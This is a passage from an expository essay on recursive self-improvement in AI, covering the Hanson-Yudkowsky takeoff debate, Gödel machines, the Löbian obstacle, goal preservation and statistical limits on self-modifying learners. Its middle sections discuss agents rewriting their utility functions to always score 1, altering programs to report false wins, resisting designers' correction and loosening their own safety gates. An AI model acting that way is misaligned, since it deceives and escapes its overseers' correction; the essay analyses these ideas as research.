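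Yudkowsky's fuller answer, "Observing Optimization", came in November. He said he had never thought of deriving Hanson's predictions, because population and output don't measure how fast a process finds better designs. Suppose a new kind of wolf is 20% better at hunting but needs 10% more food. It will replace the old kind, but prey that could feed 110 old wolves can feed only 100 new ones, so the population falls even though the design has improved. He would rather have measured how quickly new adaptations replace old ones.

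That's a fair objection to using population as the measure, but it weakened Yudkowsky's original claim that after a change like sex or science, "everything proceeds faster from there". Hanson asked why anyone should worry about a speedup from a future meta-level change if past ones had no visible connection with speedups. Yudkowsky answered that he needed a close fit to the data only for precise forecasts, and that he was asking easy questions, such as whether the curves fall in the narrow range that would allow a smooth takeoff. It's hard to see why that question is easy. The answer depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find, and he had just explained why the historical record is a bad place to look for that rate.

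According to the summary of Hanson's post in *[SEQ RERUN] Eliezer’s Meta-Level Determinism*, the theory's predictions "seem to be false". But they could fail even if deeper changes matter more, because the effects of such changes may take longer to show. Suppose an economy grows by 2% a year. One invention raises output by 10% once, and another raises the growth rate to 3%. The second is much more important in the long run, but it takes almost ten years to catch up with the first. If deep changes work like this, the dates of the big accelerations won't match the dates of the innovations behind them, which makes the theory harder to test.

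### The same loop with three different outcomes

A simple equation makes it easier to see what they disagreed about. Let y be a system's ability, starting at 1, and suppose the system uses that ability to improve itself:

dy/dt = a · y^p

The left side is the rate at which ability grows. The constant a, here 0.1 per year, sets the overall pace. The exponent p describes the returns, or how much faster the system improves when it is more able. If p is 0, the system improves at the same rate however able it gets, so the improver is in effect fixed. If p is 1, doubling the ability doubles the rate of improvement.

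The equation has exact solutions. For p = 0.5, ability after t years is (1 + t/20)². For p = 1, it is e^(t/10), which is exponential growth. For p = 1.5, it is 1/(1 − t/20)², and the denominator reaches zero at year 20.

| Returns | Year 10 | Year 19 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| p = 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| p = 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| p = 1.5 | 4.0 | 400 | no finite value |

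In the last three rows the system improves its own improver, so all three count as strong self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense. Yet after twenty years the p = 0.5 system is only a third ahead of the one with a fixed improver. A system with a fixed improver can also stay ahead for a long time if its pace is faster. With p = 0 and a pace of 0.5 instead of 0.1, ability reaches 11 by year 20, and the p = 1 system doesn't overtake it until about year 27.

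Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about different contributions to p. Suppose p = q + r, where q measures how much past discoveries help a fixed improver find new ones, as when science builds on earlier science, and r measures how much discoveries strengthen the improver itself. With q = 1 and r = 0, the improver never changes, and growth is still exponential. If discoveries also feed fully into the improver, so that r = 1, then p becomes 2 and ability goes to infinity at year 10. This is close to what Yudkowsky meant by folding the graph of progress in on itself.

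But q can be negative if discoveries get harder to find as the easy ones run out. With q = −0.5 and r = 1, the loop is still completely closed, but p is only 0.5 and ability only quadruples in twenty years. We learn something about r from knowing that a system can rewrite its own searcher, but we need the sum of q and r to predict its growth.

The equation also counts against the idea that a closed loop must either stall or explode. With p = 0.5, growth continues forever at a modest pace. Yudkowsky's narrow gap does exist in the very long run, because growth stays exactly exponential only if p is exactly 1. Over twenty years the gap is much wider. Returns of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 give abilities of about 6.2, 7.4 and 9.3, and the last doesn't reach infinity until year 100.

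His prediction is more plausible if it is about the pace, a. If a were 0.1 per hour instead of 0.1 per year, even the p = 0.5 system would quadruple in less than a day, which people would call a rapid rise. If a were 0.1 per ten thousand years, they would call it a stall. Electronic hardware could plausibly make an AI's pace very different from ours. But the pace also depends on how long it takes to run experiments and make chips, which an AI can't speed up just by thinking faster.

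### Limits of the equation

Nothing real becomes infinite, so the p = 1.5 curve must stop being accurate at some point before year 20. Ord identifies a less obvious problem with the equation, which assumes that improvements feed back instantly. In practice, a system has to finish one round of improvement before it can use the results in the next. If every round takes at least some fixed time, only finitely many can happen before any date, and each adds a finite amount. Ability can then grow extremely fast but can't become infinite in a finite time.

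The difference is large even in this small example. If the p = 1.5 system updates itself once a year, it reaches about 53 at year 20 and about 5,900 by year 25. Growth therefore depends on the time each round takes as well as on the returns, and the depth of a change determines neither. A shallow change that takes an hour to test may compound many times before a deep one that takes a year produces its first gain.

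The other difficulty is that p depends on how we measure ability. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale that ranks players, giving a p of 0. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so if we measure the odds of beating a fixed opponent, the same programs have improved exponentially, giving a p of 1. This weakens Yudkowsky's argument from human evolution, because "exponentially more time for each step" means nothing until we define one step in intelligence. Some conclusions hold on either scale, though, such as that ability goes to infinity at some date, since its logarithm would do the same.

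In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky named the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much thinking ability a system gains when it applies what it already has to improving itself. He noted that there were several formulas for sudden speedups in economic or technological growth, but very little formal work on Good's intelligence explosion. As a next step, he proposed that each side write down its return curves and state which ones history had ruled out.

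This partly provides what Hanson asked for in 2008. It also gives the ladder of levels a more modest role. Access to the cognitive level is one reason to expect high returns, but the returns still have to be measured and could be low.

### Mahoney's request for a model

An equation can't be used to find p, because p is one of its inputs. On 15 June 2008, eight days before Hanson and Yudkowsky's first exchange, Matt Mahoney asked SL4 for a model that might be used to find it. *Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney 2008) requested a simulated environment in which simple agents make themselves more intelligent. He ruled out genetic algorithms, which make random changes and use an outside test to select among them, and agents that receive instructions on how to improve. The agents had to work out how to improve themselves, perhaps by editing their own code in a simplified language. He knew of no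 such model, and asked why anyone should believe that people were close to recursive self-improvement if nobody could produce even a toy version.

Mahoney listed arguments on both sides. One of those against was that a program can't output another program of greater algorithmic complexity. A program's algorithmic complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Apart from a small constant, the argument's claim is true if the first program gets no outside information. If 1,000 bits of code write a successor, those bits plus an instruction to run them are a complete description of the successor. But a program can become much more capable with almost no added complexity. Changing the step size in the six-line search program from 5 to 40 adds one digit to the code and triples the final score. The limit also doesn't apply to a program that runs experiments, because it takes in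 new information from the world.

He also argued that an agent able to reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. The claim about testing is doubtful, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check that 83 times 97 equals 8,051. Similarly, a programmer who plays chess badly can tell which of two chess programs is better by having them play each other.

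However, the chess match is an outside test, and excluding those is the hardest part of Mahoney's request. An agent that chooses its own measure of intelligence can choose an easy one, much as H59 got a high rating in Eurisko without discovering anything. A fixed test would keep the agent from changing one part of the modification procedure, but Baum thought minds might work that way anyway. Mahoney's conditions therefore exclude many systems that could improve a great deal, and a working model with a fixed test would still have been useful evidence about returns.

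## Proofs about agents that may rewrite their own searcher, policy or goals, 2003 to 2025

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, provided it first proves that the rewrite is worth making. This paper design for recursive self-improvement came five years before Mahoney asked SL4 for a working model. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss institute IDSIA, named the machine after Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that arithmetic formulas can refer to themselves.

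### How a Gödel machine decides to rewrite itself

The machine's lifetime is divided into steps, and a utility function scores how well things can be expected to go. In the standard version, the score is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life. At the first step, the memory holds two programs. The problem solver deals with the outside world and may do so poorly. The proof searcher looks for proofs about the whole machine, including the searcher itself.

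The proof searcher starts from axioms, statements it may use without proof. They describe how each hardware instruction changes the memory, which inputs count as reward, what resources computation uses, what the programmers know about the environment, and the utility function. They also describe the initial software, including the searcher itself. Schmidhuber points out that this isn't circular, since a program can print its own text.

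The searcher then tries out many small programs that write proofs. Along the way, these programs also write candidate rewrites of the machine. The searcher is looking for a proof of one kind of statement, which Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

utility of making this rewrite now > utility of carrying on as before

When it finds one, the machine runs the rewrite, which may overwrite all the software. Only a few parts of memory that the hardware reserves, such as the clock, cannot be overwritten.

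"Carrying on as before" includes searching for other rewrites. Suppose a machine has 100 hours left and earns 10 points an hour. It has found rewrite A, which would raise this to 12, and its axioms imply that its searcher will find rewrite B in another 10 hours, which would raise it to 20. If A would delete the searcher, adopting A now earns 1,200 points, while waiting for B earns 100 + 1,800 = 1,900. The target theorem for A is then false, and the machine will not prove it if its axioms are true. If A leaves the searcher alone, adopting A now earns 120 + 1,800 = 1,920 points, which is more than the 1,900 from waiting, so the target theorem is true.

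Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs no hierarchy of meta levels, unlike the six-line search program, which needed another loop for every level. A better searcher is valuable only because of the rewards that follow from what it finds, and the machine's expected sum of future rewards already includes those. The same is true of a change to whatever would later change the searcher.

Schmidhuber's examples of possible rewrites cover every layer. The machine might give the searcher a larger share of its time, or change only the problem solver. It might add proven theorems to its axioms to shorten later proofs. If the best possible life consists of pressing one lever as fast as possible, it might delete the searcher to save time. It might also spend 10 years of a 100-year life building faster hardware. If it receives no reward during those years, its total reward still increases if the new hardware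 raises its yearly reward by more than about 11%.

He also proved what he called a global optimality theorem, which says that whenever the machine makes a rewrite, doing so was better than waiting for the searcher to find something else. The proof takes only a few lines because the target theorem already states this. He assumes that the axioms are consistent, but strictly they must also be true, because consistent axioms can imply falsehoods. The result is weaker than the word "global" suggests, because it compares the rewrite only with what this searcher would have gone on to do. If the searcher is very poor, the machine can make an "optimal" rewrite that a programmer could easily improve.

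The design does give a concrete reason for letting the modification procedure change. Goertzel had argued that a fixed metaprogram could in principle reach any level of intelligence, given enough memory and processing power. Schmidhuber looked at search methods by Leonid Levin and Marcus Hutter that use such a fixed searcher. These methods are as fast as possible apart from a constant factor, but he put that factor at typically far more than 10^1000. A Gödel machine could remove the factor by changing its searcher, if it could find the required proof, while a system with a fixed searcher could not.

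### Proofs are expensive

Finding the proof is the main difficulty. The searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of time equal to the probability it assigns to that program. If the right program is 100 bits long, and each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, its share is one part in 2^100, so the search takes about 10^30 times as long as running that program directly. A rewrite might remove this slowdown, but the machine would have to find the first such rewrite with the slow searcher. Programmers could help by adding useful theorems to the axioms at the start, but Schmidhuber left open which ones to add.

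A rewrite could be useful even though no proof of its usefulness exists, because Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber answered that people can't do much about such cases either. That isn't fully convincing, because people often adopt improvements without proof. For example, a programmer who finds that a new version runs faster on a thousand test cases will normally use it.

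Before the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's group had built learners with a less demanding test for accepting changes. These learners modified themselves without proof and from time to time undid the changes that hadn't been followed by a lasting rise in their rate of reward. Schmidhuber considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, but the earlier learners had solved a difficult task. Recent experiments named after the Gödel machine also rely on tests.

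Requiring proof would have stopped the edits to Eurisko's control code that caused bugs. It would probably also have stopped nearly everything useful Eurisko did, because nobody could have proved in advance that a new heuristic for designing fleets would win battles.

A proof is also only as good as its axioms. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits are both 1. If the programmers meant those bits to signal a finished job, the machine has an incentive to find the easiest way to get the signal, whether or not it finishes the job. It can correctly prove that doing so is useful under its utility function.

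### Trusting a successor's proofs

A proof-based agent runs into a different problem when it considers replacing itself with another proof-based agent. Suppose an agent takes only actions that it can prove safe in a theory T, a set of axioms and rules of inference. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. It can't predict the successor's actions, because the successor is meant to be better at finding good ones. It knows only that the successor will have a proof in T that each action it takes is safe.

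To approve the successor, the agent must infer "this action is safe" from "T proves that this action is safe". The agent reasons inside T, which in general does not allow this inference, even though anyone who trusts T would make it without thinking about it.

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can already prove P. Here T is any theory strong enough for arithmetic. The argument is short:

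1. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P is true".
2. Add "P is false" to T as an extra axiom. The enlarged theory then proves that T does not prove P.
3. If T does not prove P, then adding "P is false" to T can't cause a contradiction. So the enlarged theory has proved its own consistency.
4. Gödel showed that only an inconsistent theory can do that. So T contradicts "P is false", which means that T proves P.

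If T could make the step for every action, it would therefore prove that every action is safe, including the harmful ones.

In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, published *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. They called agents "tiling" if each one approves building another very like itself, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The simplest version of such an agent fails because of Löb's theorem.

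One workaround is to give the first agent a stronger theory. Let T1 be T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true. An agent that uses T1 can approve a successor that uses T, but that successor can't approve another agent that uses T. If the first agent starts ten levels above T, ten replacements are possible, each with a weaker theory than the last, and then the process stops. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

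The Löb problem is different from the ordinary limits of proof, though the two are easy to confuse. In a discussion titled *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, one person proposed requiring a proof of safety for every change, and thought it acceptable to lose the safe changes that have no proof. The reply was that the institute's work starts from this point, and that the Löb problem has nothing to do with a few safe changes being unprovable. An agent could do without some odd improvements, but it's much worse if it can't approve the most ordinary one, a faster version of itself that reasons in the same way.

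The problem seems to affect the Gödel machine as well. Schmidhuber thought it might be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worth the short time the change takes. But a faster searcher is useful only if the rewrites it finds are good, and the machine usually has no information about them except that they will come with proofs from its own axioms. The global optimality theorem doesn't help, because we prove it from outside the machine, assuming that the axioms are sound.

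There are exceptions. If the axioms imply exactly what the searcher will find, as with rewrite B, the machine can judge the discovery directly. A machine with a finite life also deals only with proofs up to a certain length. For any one statement, T can show that no proof below that length is misleading, but the obvious way to show it is to go through all the proofs, which is the work the faster searcher was supposed to do.

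Another option is to exempt the standard of proof from change. The agent could approve any successor that keeps the same proof checker and the same rule for using it, without asking whether the proofs are true. This resembles Lenat's protected block of code. But no later agent could then adopt a better theory, however good the reasons for it.

Probabilistic reasoning may offer a better solution. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle from Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents preserve their properties, but Demski and colleagues sketch some basic results of that kind for agents that maximize expected utility. So Löb's theorem is a problem for agents that insist on certainty, and it's less clear how much of a problem it is for others.

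### Why an agent might protect its goals

A Gödel machine can rewrite its utility function, which is also a standard of judgement. When asked whether the machine might switch to a bogus utility function that promises huge rewards, Schmidhuber answered that it can't, because it would first have to prove that the switch is useful according to its current utility function.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, made a similar argument informally and for AI systems in general. He expected any sufficiently advanced AI to have certain tendencies, including improving itself and protecting its goals, unless its designers counteract them. A system whose goal is to win at chess would judge a proposed change of goal by how many games it would win afterwards. It would reject the change because a future version with a different goal would win fewer games.

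He did expect such systems to clarify their goals. A talk version, Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), uses the example of a chess player that should also play checkers, and so has to decide how to weigh one game against the other. A utility function settles this by giving every outcome a number. Adding this function changes the system's goals in one sense, but the system could favor the change because it helps with both of its existing goals.

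The informal argument assumes that an agent judges its future by its present goals and foresees how changing those goals would alter its behaviour, but an agent might do neither. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out what happens in each case.

### Three agents and an easy way to win

In their model, one part of every action affects the world, and the other determines what the agent will be like at the next step. In one version, the second part selects the agent's next policy, the rule that gives an action for every possible history of actions and observations. In the other version, it selects the next utility function, and the agent then adopts a policy that is optimal under that function.

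An agent that can edit its goals has nearly the same power over its behaviour as one that can edit its policy. A new utility function changes behaviour only by changing the policy. Conversely, any ordinary policy is the best one for some utility function, such as one that gives the highest score for doing exactly what the policy prescribes. Editing goals can therefore produce any behaviour that editing the policy could.

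Everitt and colleagues use the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Because of a bug, the agent can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. What it does depends on how it calculates the value of typing the command:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
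- An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function, but predicts its future actions as if a change to itself would have no effect on them.
- A realistic agent judges the future by its current utility function and takes into account that a changed agent will act differently.

To illustrate how they differ, suppose the agent weights each step's reward 90% as much as the previous step's, so a steady reward of r per step is worth 10r in total. Suppose also that it earns 0.5 per step when it tries to win and would earn 0.1 if it no longer cared about winning.

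| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching to "always 1" | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Keeps the goal |

Each row has a theorem. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that is always 1 is optimal in any environment, since no other choice can have a higher value. In the worst case, the agent would then care only about surviving to keep receiving its score. An ignorant agent values all self-modifications equally, so it might damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function, at least in the situations it actually reaches.

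Designers build an ignorant agent if they forget that an agent can affect itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes traditional models of rational action as treating the agent as cleanly separated from its environment. An agent that relies on such a model cannot represent the damage it could do to its own computer.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved that an agent of roughly the realistic kind will not modify its utility function. His agent modifies itself only if doing so strictly increases value. Everitt and colleagues dropped this condition, so their result holds even if the agent breaks ties at random. This matters for safety because the result covers everything an optimal agent might do, rather than showing only that one well-behaved option exists.

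All three agents can make the same edits and differ only in how they evaluate those edits, so we can't tell which of the three an agent is from how deeply it can modify itself.

### What the realistic agent's theorem leaves out

Everitt and colleagues admit that the realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", because its value function measures what they count as good performance. Their less obvious result is that the good behaviour survives any number of rewrites. This depends on strong assumptions, including that the agent knows exactly what each change to itself would do.

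The model also assumes that the environment can't respond to changes inside the agent. Without this assumption, an agent can have good reason to change its goals. Suppose a blackmailer can read the agent's code and will make a threat only if the agent would give in. The agent could then serve its present goals better by coming to hate giving in so much that threatening it would be pointless. This is consistent with Schmidhuber's account, since he allowed changes to the utility function that are provably better by the old one.

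The theorem also covers only changes inside the agent. A realistic chess player won't alter its utility function to return 1, but it might alter the chess program so that it reports wins. H59 exploited Eurisko's ratings in a similar way.

A realistic agent will also resist its designers' attempts to correct its original goal if that goal was wrong, for the same reason that it refuses to switch to "always 1". If the designers intended its utility function to change as it learned more about what they wanted, it would have an incentive to stop learning. It may stop exploring too, because trying things out usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

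This suggests a better deadline for safety work than Yudkowsky's machine-code deadline. Designers need to get the agent's goals right, or make them correctable, before the agent can predict how changing them would affect its behaviour. It could be able to do that long before it edits machine code.

### Edits that outrun the evidence

A realistic agent knows the consequences of its edits, but a learning system has to estimate them from limited data. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) asked when such a system can keep revising itself and still learn reliably.

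A simple learner shows how self-modification can go wrong. It is given points on a line, each labelled + or −, and has to predict the labels of new points. Its rules are polynomials, and it predicts + wherever the polynomial is positive. Suppose it has seen ten points labelled by coin toss. A straight line will probably get several of them wrong. Each time the learner edits itself to allow a higher power of x, it can fit the data at least as well as before, and with powers up to x^9 it can fit any ten labels perfectly. But none of these edits improves its predictions for new points labelled by coin toss, which will still be wrong about half the time.

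The usual measure of this danger is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. The dimension is 10 for polynomials with powers up to x^9 on a line. When a family can fit any labels, a good fit is no evidence that the learner has found a real pattern.

Wang and colleagues use a standard definition of reliable learning called PAC, short for "probably approximately correct". A family of rules is PAC learnable if some number of examples is enough, wherever they come from, to find with high probability a rule nearly as good as the best in the family. By a classical result, a fixed family is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

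A self-modifying learner has no fixed family of rules, so Wang and colleagues combine all the families it could reach by following its own method of choosing edits. Their main theorem is that this combined family is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

The limit must apply to the combined family of all rules the learner could reach by editing itself, not just to the family it is using at any one time. Suppose a learner always holds one rule but can replace it with any other. Each one-rule family has a VC dimension of 0, the lowest possible, but the combined family contains every rule, so its VC dimension has no limit.

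The theorem assumes that all examples come independently from the same unchanging source, that any validation data (examples set aside for testing) are independent of the training data, and that the loss from any error is bounded. The analysis counts examples but ignores running time, and it considers changes to one part of the learner at a time. If several parts change together, the limit has to apply to everything they can reach in combination.

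### Five axes of change

Wang and colleagues sort self-modification into five axes, according to which part of the learner changes:

| Axis | What changes | Effect on the rules within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | The rules it can express | Can add more |
| Architectural | Its wiring, depth or flow of information | Can add more, if the new design expresses more |
| Algorithmic | How it searches for a rule | None, if the family stays the same |
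| Substrate | The machine and memory it runs on | Usually none, but too little memory can ruin learning |
| Metacognitive | Which edits it considers and accepts | Can keep some out of reach |

This answers Szegedy's 2002 objection more precisely. A learnable problem stays learnable, from about the same number of examples, after a move between two computers that can run the same programs, though the time needed may be very different. Similarly, on the algorithmic axis, no change to the search method can restore the guarantee if the family of rules has an infinite VC dimension.

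Whether a change alters parameters or code does not determine where it falls on these axes. Tuning a learning rate, which sets how far a learner adjusts itself after each error, leaves the family of rules unchanged. Raising the highest power in the polynomial example enlarges the family, even though it too only changes a number, perhaps in the same settings file.

### Two gates

Wang and colleagues propose an acceptance test to keep a learner within safe limits. An edit passes only if it lowers the error on the validation data by a clear margin and the new rules lie within a family of limited VC dimension fixed in advance.

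The test includes a margin because measured errors are imprecise. If each measurement could be off by 2 percentage points, the old version might look 2 points worse than it is and the new one 2 points better, so an apparent gain of 4 points could be no real improvement. If the test requires an apparent gain of 5 points, a version that passes has a real gain of at least 1 point, apart from a small chance that the validation data are unrepresentative.

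This certainty requires a lot of data. Ignoring constant factors, a family with a VC dimension of 100 needs about 250,000 validation examples for this degree of precision. The test also limits the number of edits. If the learner starts with an error of 30% and the best rule in the permitted family has an error of 10%, the learner can make at most 20 edits that each reduce its error by one percentage point. For further progress, somebody has to enlarge the permitted family, which requires more data.

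A learner can still learn without the guarantee. Wang and colleagues note that modern neural networks often do far better than worst-case theory predicts. Their proof that a learner will drive itself past the limit also requires a rather odd utility function, which gives the learner a bonus for increasing its own capacity. Without the bonus, the learner may or may not pass the limit.

The agents in these proofs also count only immediate gains in utility. Like a Gödel machine, they make an edit only if they can prove that it increases utility. But a Gödel machine whose utility depended on its accuracy over its whole life would have to count the later harm too. The utility-learning tension that Wang and colleagues describe is therefore mainly a problem for agents that judge edits by quick results. Most practical systems, such as a coding agent that revises its program until the visible tests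 pass, judge edits this way.

The position paper *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the theorem to safety training. Human feedback is a limited set of examples from which a system has to generalize. The paper argues that if the system can keep enlarging what it is able to express, a finite amount of correction may no longer carry over to new situations. Correction could then fail even if the system doesn't resist it, unlike Everitt's realistic agent, which resists correction because it would lose by it. The argument relies on the same worst-case reasoning as the theorem, so it shows that the guarantee can disappear, but not how often correction would fail in practice.

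### Changing the standard itself

The two gates protect a learner only while they stay in place. If the learner can edit them, an edit that loosens the limit may score well on its own utility function. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates unchangeable, having something outside the learner enforce them, or requiring every change to the gates to preserve the same limit. They acknowledge that this leads to a regress in which each safeguard needs another to protect it, and do not claim to have solved it.

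Schmidhuber had avoided the regress by using one criterion to judge everything, including changes to the criterion itself. This works in theory if the axioms are sound and the utility function is right, but a mistake in either affects every later judgement. A gate enforced from outside doesn't depend on the agent's utility function being right, but somebody else has to decide when to change the gate.

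None of these results gives special status to source code or machine code. Those that distinguish between changes do so by what the changed part does, such as whether it determines which rules a learner can express or how the learner searches among them. This supports defining levels by role, as the six-line search program suggested.

These results also support treating changes to an agent's standard of judgement as a special case. An agent that changes its policy or search method can still judge the outcome by the same standard. If it changes its utility function, theory of proof or acceptance test, it must use the old standard to approve the new one, and afterwards it no longer has the old standard to check whether the change was a mistake.

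## Where learning ends and self-programming begins, 2010 to 2026

Wang and colleagues count a change in how a learner searches as self-modification, even a change to a single number. By that standard, nearly every program that learns also modifies itself. Goertzel said much the same in 2010, in an argument about whether early AI systems would be safe to experiment with.

In the blog post *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) disputed a belief he had met among people around the institute, which he called the "Scary Idea". They thought that anyone who built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, would very probably wipe out humanity unless the design came with something like a proof of safety. Goertzel knew these people well, because the institute had helped fund OpenCog, his open-source AGI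 project, and he had been the institute's Director of Research for a while.

He wanted to build simple AGIs first, such as "artificial toddlers", and develop a theory of AGI ethics from how they behaved. He accepted that a hard takeoff was possible, but thought it very unlikely before an AGI had clearly shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human. The plan depends on his being right about this, because the experiments would be dangerous from the start if a toddler-level system could rewrite itself into something far smarter.

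In a comment from the same period, Goertzel wrote that the first human-level AGIs wouldn't be smart enough to massively increase their own intelligence. He added that people around the institute often abused the term "self-modifying". Nearly all learning involves some self-modification, he said, and the two are tricky to separate rigorously.

Somebody quoted this on LessWrong and asked why an AGI researcher would get it so wrong. One reader answered that toddlers "self-modify into people using brains made out of meat". Another replied that growing up doesn't count, because self-modification in AGI means understanding the fundamental architecture of your own mind and improving it on purpose. A third objected that understanding and purpose are useful for describing humanlike agents, but that a definition built on them doesn't fit minds in general.

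Eurisko edited its own control code and overwrote basic parts of Lisp, but the strict definition doesn't count this as self-modification because Eurisko hardly understood either. Anyone worried about safety would want the term to cover clumsy edits as well as skilful ones. The broad definition is too inclusive, since it counts making a promise or learning a fact, both of which change how a person behaves afterwards. A term that covers promises along with rebuilt brains doesn't help decide which experiments to allow.

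Goertzel was right that the boundary is blurry, but this doesn't support his claim about toddler-level AGIs. Whether such a system could redesign itself depends on its skills, whatever we call the redesigning. The reader who defended the strict definition had a better argument on this point. An AGI that matches a toddler by some measures could far exceed adults by others, and it would find its own source code much easier to understand than people find their brains. Goertzel's 2002 view that programming is harder to master than human language would count against this, but it rested on intuition.

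### The same ten processes in two systems

A year later Goertzel tried to define the boundary properly. He had planned to write about OpenCog for a workshop on self-programming, the term AGI researchers were starting to use for a system constructing or revising its own programs. He found self-programming so hard to distinguish from learning that he wrote about the distinction instead, in *Self-Programming = Learning about Intelligence-Critical System Features* (2011).

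Informally, a system programs itself when it changes the code that guides its thinking, and it learns when it changes the knowledge that this code uses. Goertzel compared learning only with self-programming that raises intelligence, because learning, as he used the word, makes a system more intelligent, while reprogramming can make it less so.

He imagined two systems. System B has ten built-in mental processes that create and share knowledge. System A has only a simple "agent operating system", in which separate programs can run and adapt to one another, and somebody loads it with ten programs that closely match B's processes. If B improves one of its ten processes, it has changed its own machinery, which is self-programming, whereas the same improvement in A changes only its content, which is ordinary learning.

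OpenCog could have had this problem within a single system. Its programmers could write a process in C++ or Python, or as a schema in a Lisp-like language called Combo, which ran significantly slower and had no good debugger. The team also planned to let OpenCog read its own C++ and Python code, reason about it, write a modified version and recompile itself. It could then improve its inference process by editing either C++ or a schema, depending on which the programmers had used. Goertzel asked whether the two cases would be fundamentally different, and answered "Not really." In March 2002 he had put C++ code and schemas on different levels of his stack of machines.

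He was right about what the system learns, but the two edits carry different risks. A mistake in C++ can crash the whole program, while an interpreter can often stop one faulty schema and leave the rest running. So a safety engineer could still have good reason to treat the two edits differently.

### Measuring what is critical

One way out is to let the designers of each system decide what counts as its infrastructure. Goertzel found this unsatisfying, because the word would then mean something different for every design. He made infrastructure a matter of degree instead. A feature of a system, such as a function or a stored fact, is "intelligence-critical" to the extent that changes in it help to predict changes in the system's intelligence. Goertzel then defined:

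degree of self-programming = amount learned × intelligence-criticality

Suppose an AI spends a week making a small improvement to its inference process and memorizing many bus timetables. On scales from 0 to 1, the amount it learned is 0.2 for inference, which has a criticality of 0.9, and 0.9 for buses, which have a criticality of 0.1. Multiplying the amount learned by the criticality gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the inference work and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the timetables. The improvement to inference therefore counts as twice as much self-programming, whether the inference process is implemented in C++ or as a schema.

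Goertzel also suggested measuring a whole system's tendency towards self-programming by the average criticality of what it learns. Weighted by the amount learned, the average for this week is 0.27 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.25. He guessed that a high average would help in an environment that changes a lot, if the system does much better with all its resources than with a small part of them.

The formula is only useful if we can measure criticality. To try this on the six-line search program, we treat its final score as its intelligence, start it at 12, and give it as many tries as it needs. If we compare versions with step sizes from 1 to 10, every one ends on the small hill with a score of 10. The step size then doesn't help us predict the score, so its criticality is zero. If we compare step sizes from 1 to 60, every version with a step size of 16 or less ends with a score of 10, every version with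 31 or more ends with 30, and the results in between depend on luck. The step size now predicts the score very well, although only the set of variants has changed. Goertzel acknowledged that his measures need a probability distribution over possible histories, and in some versions over possible systems, but he didn't say how to choose one.

Backup components cause another difficulty. If a system has two copies of a vital part and needs only one, changing either copy alone makes no difference, so each has a criticality of zero. Testing features in pairs would reveal that the part is vital, but a system with 1,000 features has 499,500 pairs. At an hour per test, one machine would need 57 years to test them all.

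The two factors in the formula also overlap. Goertzel measured the amount learned about a feature by how well the change in that feature correlates with a gain in intelligence. By this definition, the AI learned hardly anything from the timetables unless they made it noticeably more intelligent, and my figure of 0.9 would be wrong. The example works only if "amount learned" has its everyday meaning.

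So criticality can be measured for one feature at a time, once somebody has chosen a test of ability and a range of changes to try. Programmers do something like this when they remove one component and see how far the score drops. But Goertzel wanted a measure that works across designs, and it isn't clear what range of changes to a C++ function would match a given range of changes to a network's weights.

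### Building programs from actions

Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues (2012), in *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence*, drew the boundary between learning and self-programming by what a system builds. They started from a fixed, finite set of primitive actions that the system can perform. They defined a program as a structure made of these actions, and data as parts that the system can't execute. A system programs itself when it is given a goal and a set of actions and combines the actions into a program that it expects to reach the goal. Its designers supply the principles for doing this, and the system works out the details from experience.

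They distinguished three levels by how deeply this process affects the system:

- At level one, the system builds programs only from the actions it already has.
- At level two, it also makes new primitive actions.
- At level three, it can also change the principles by which it does these things, including by replacing programs that its designers gave it.

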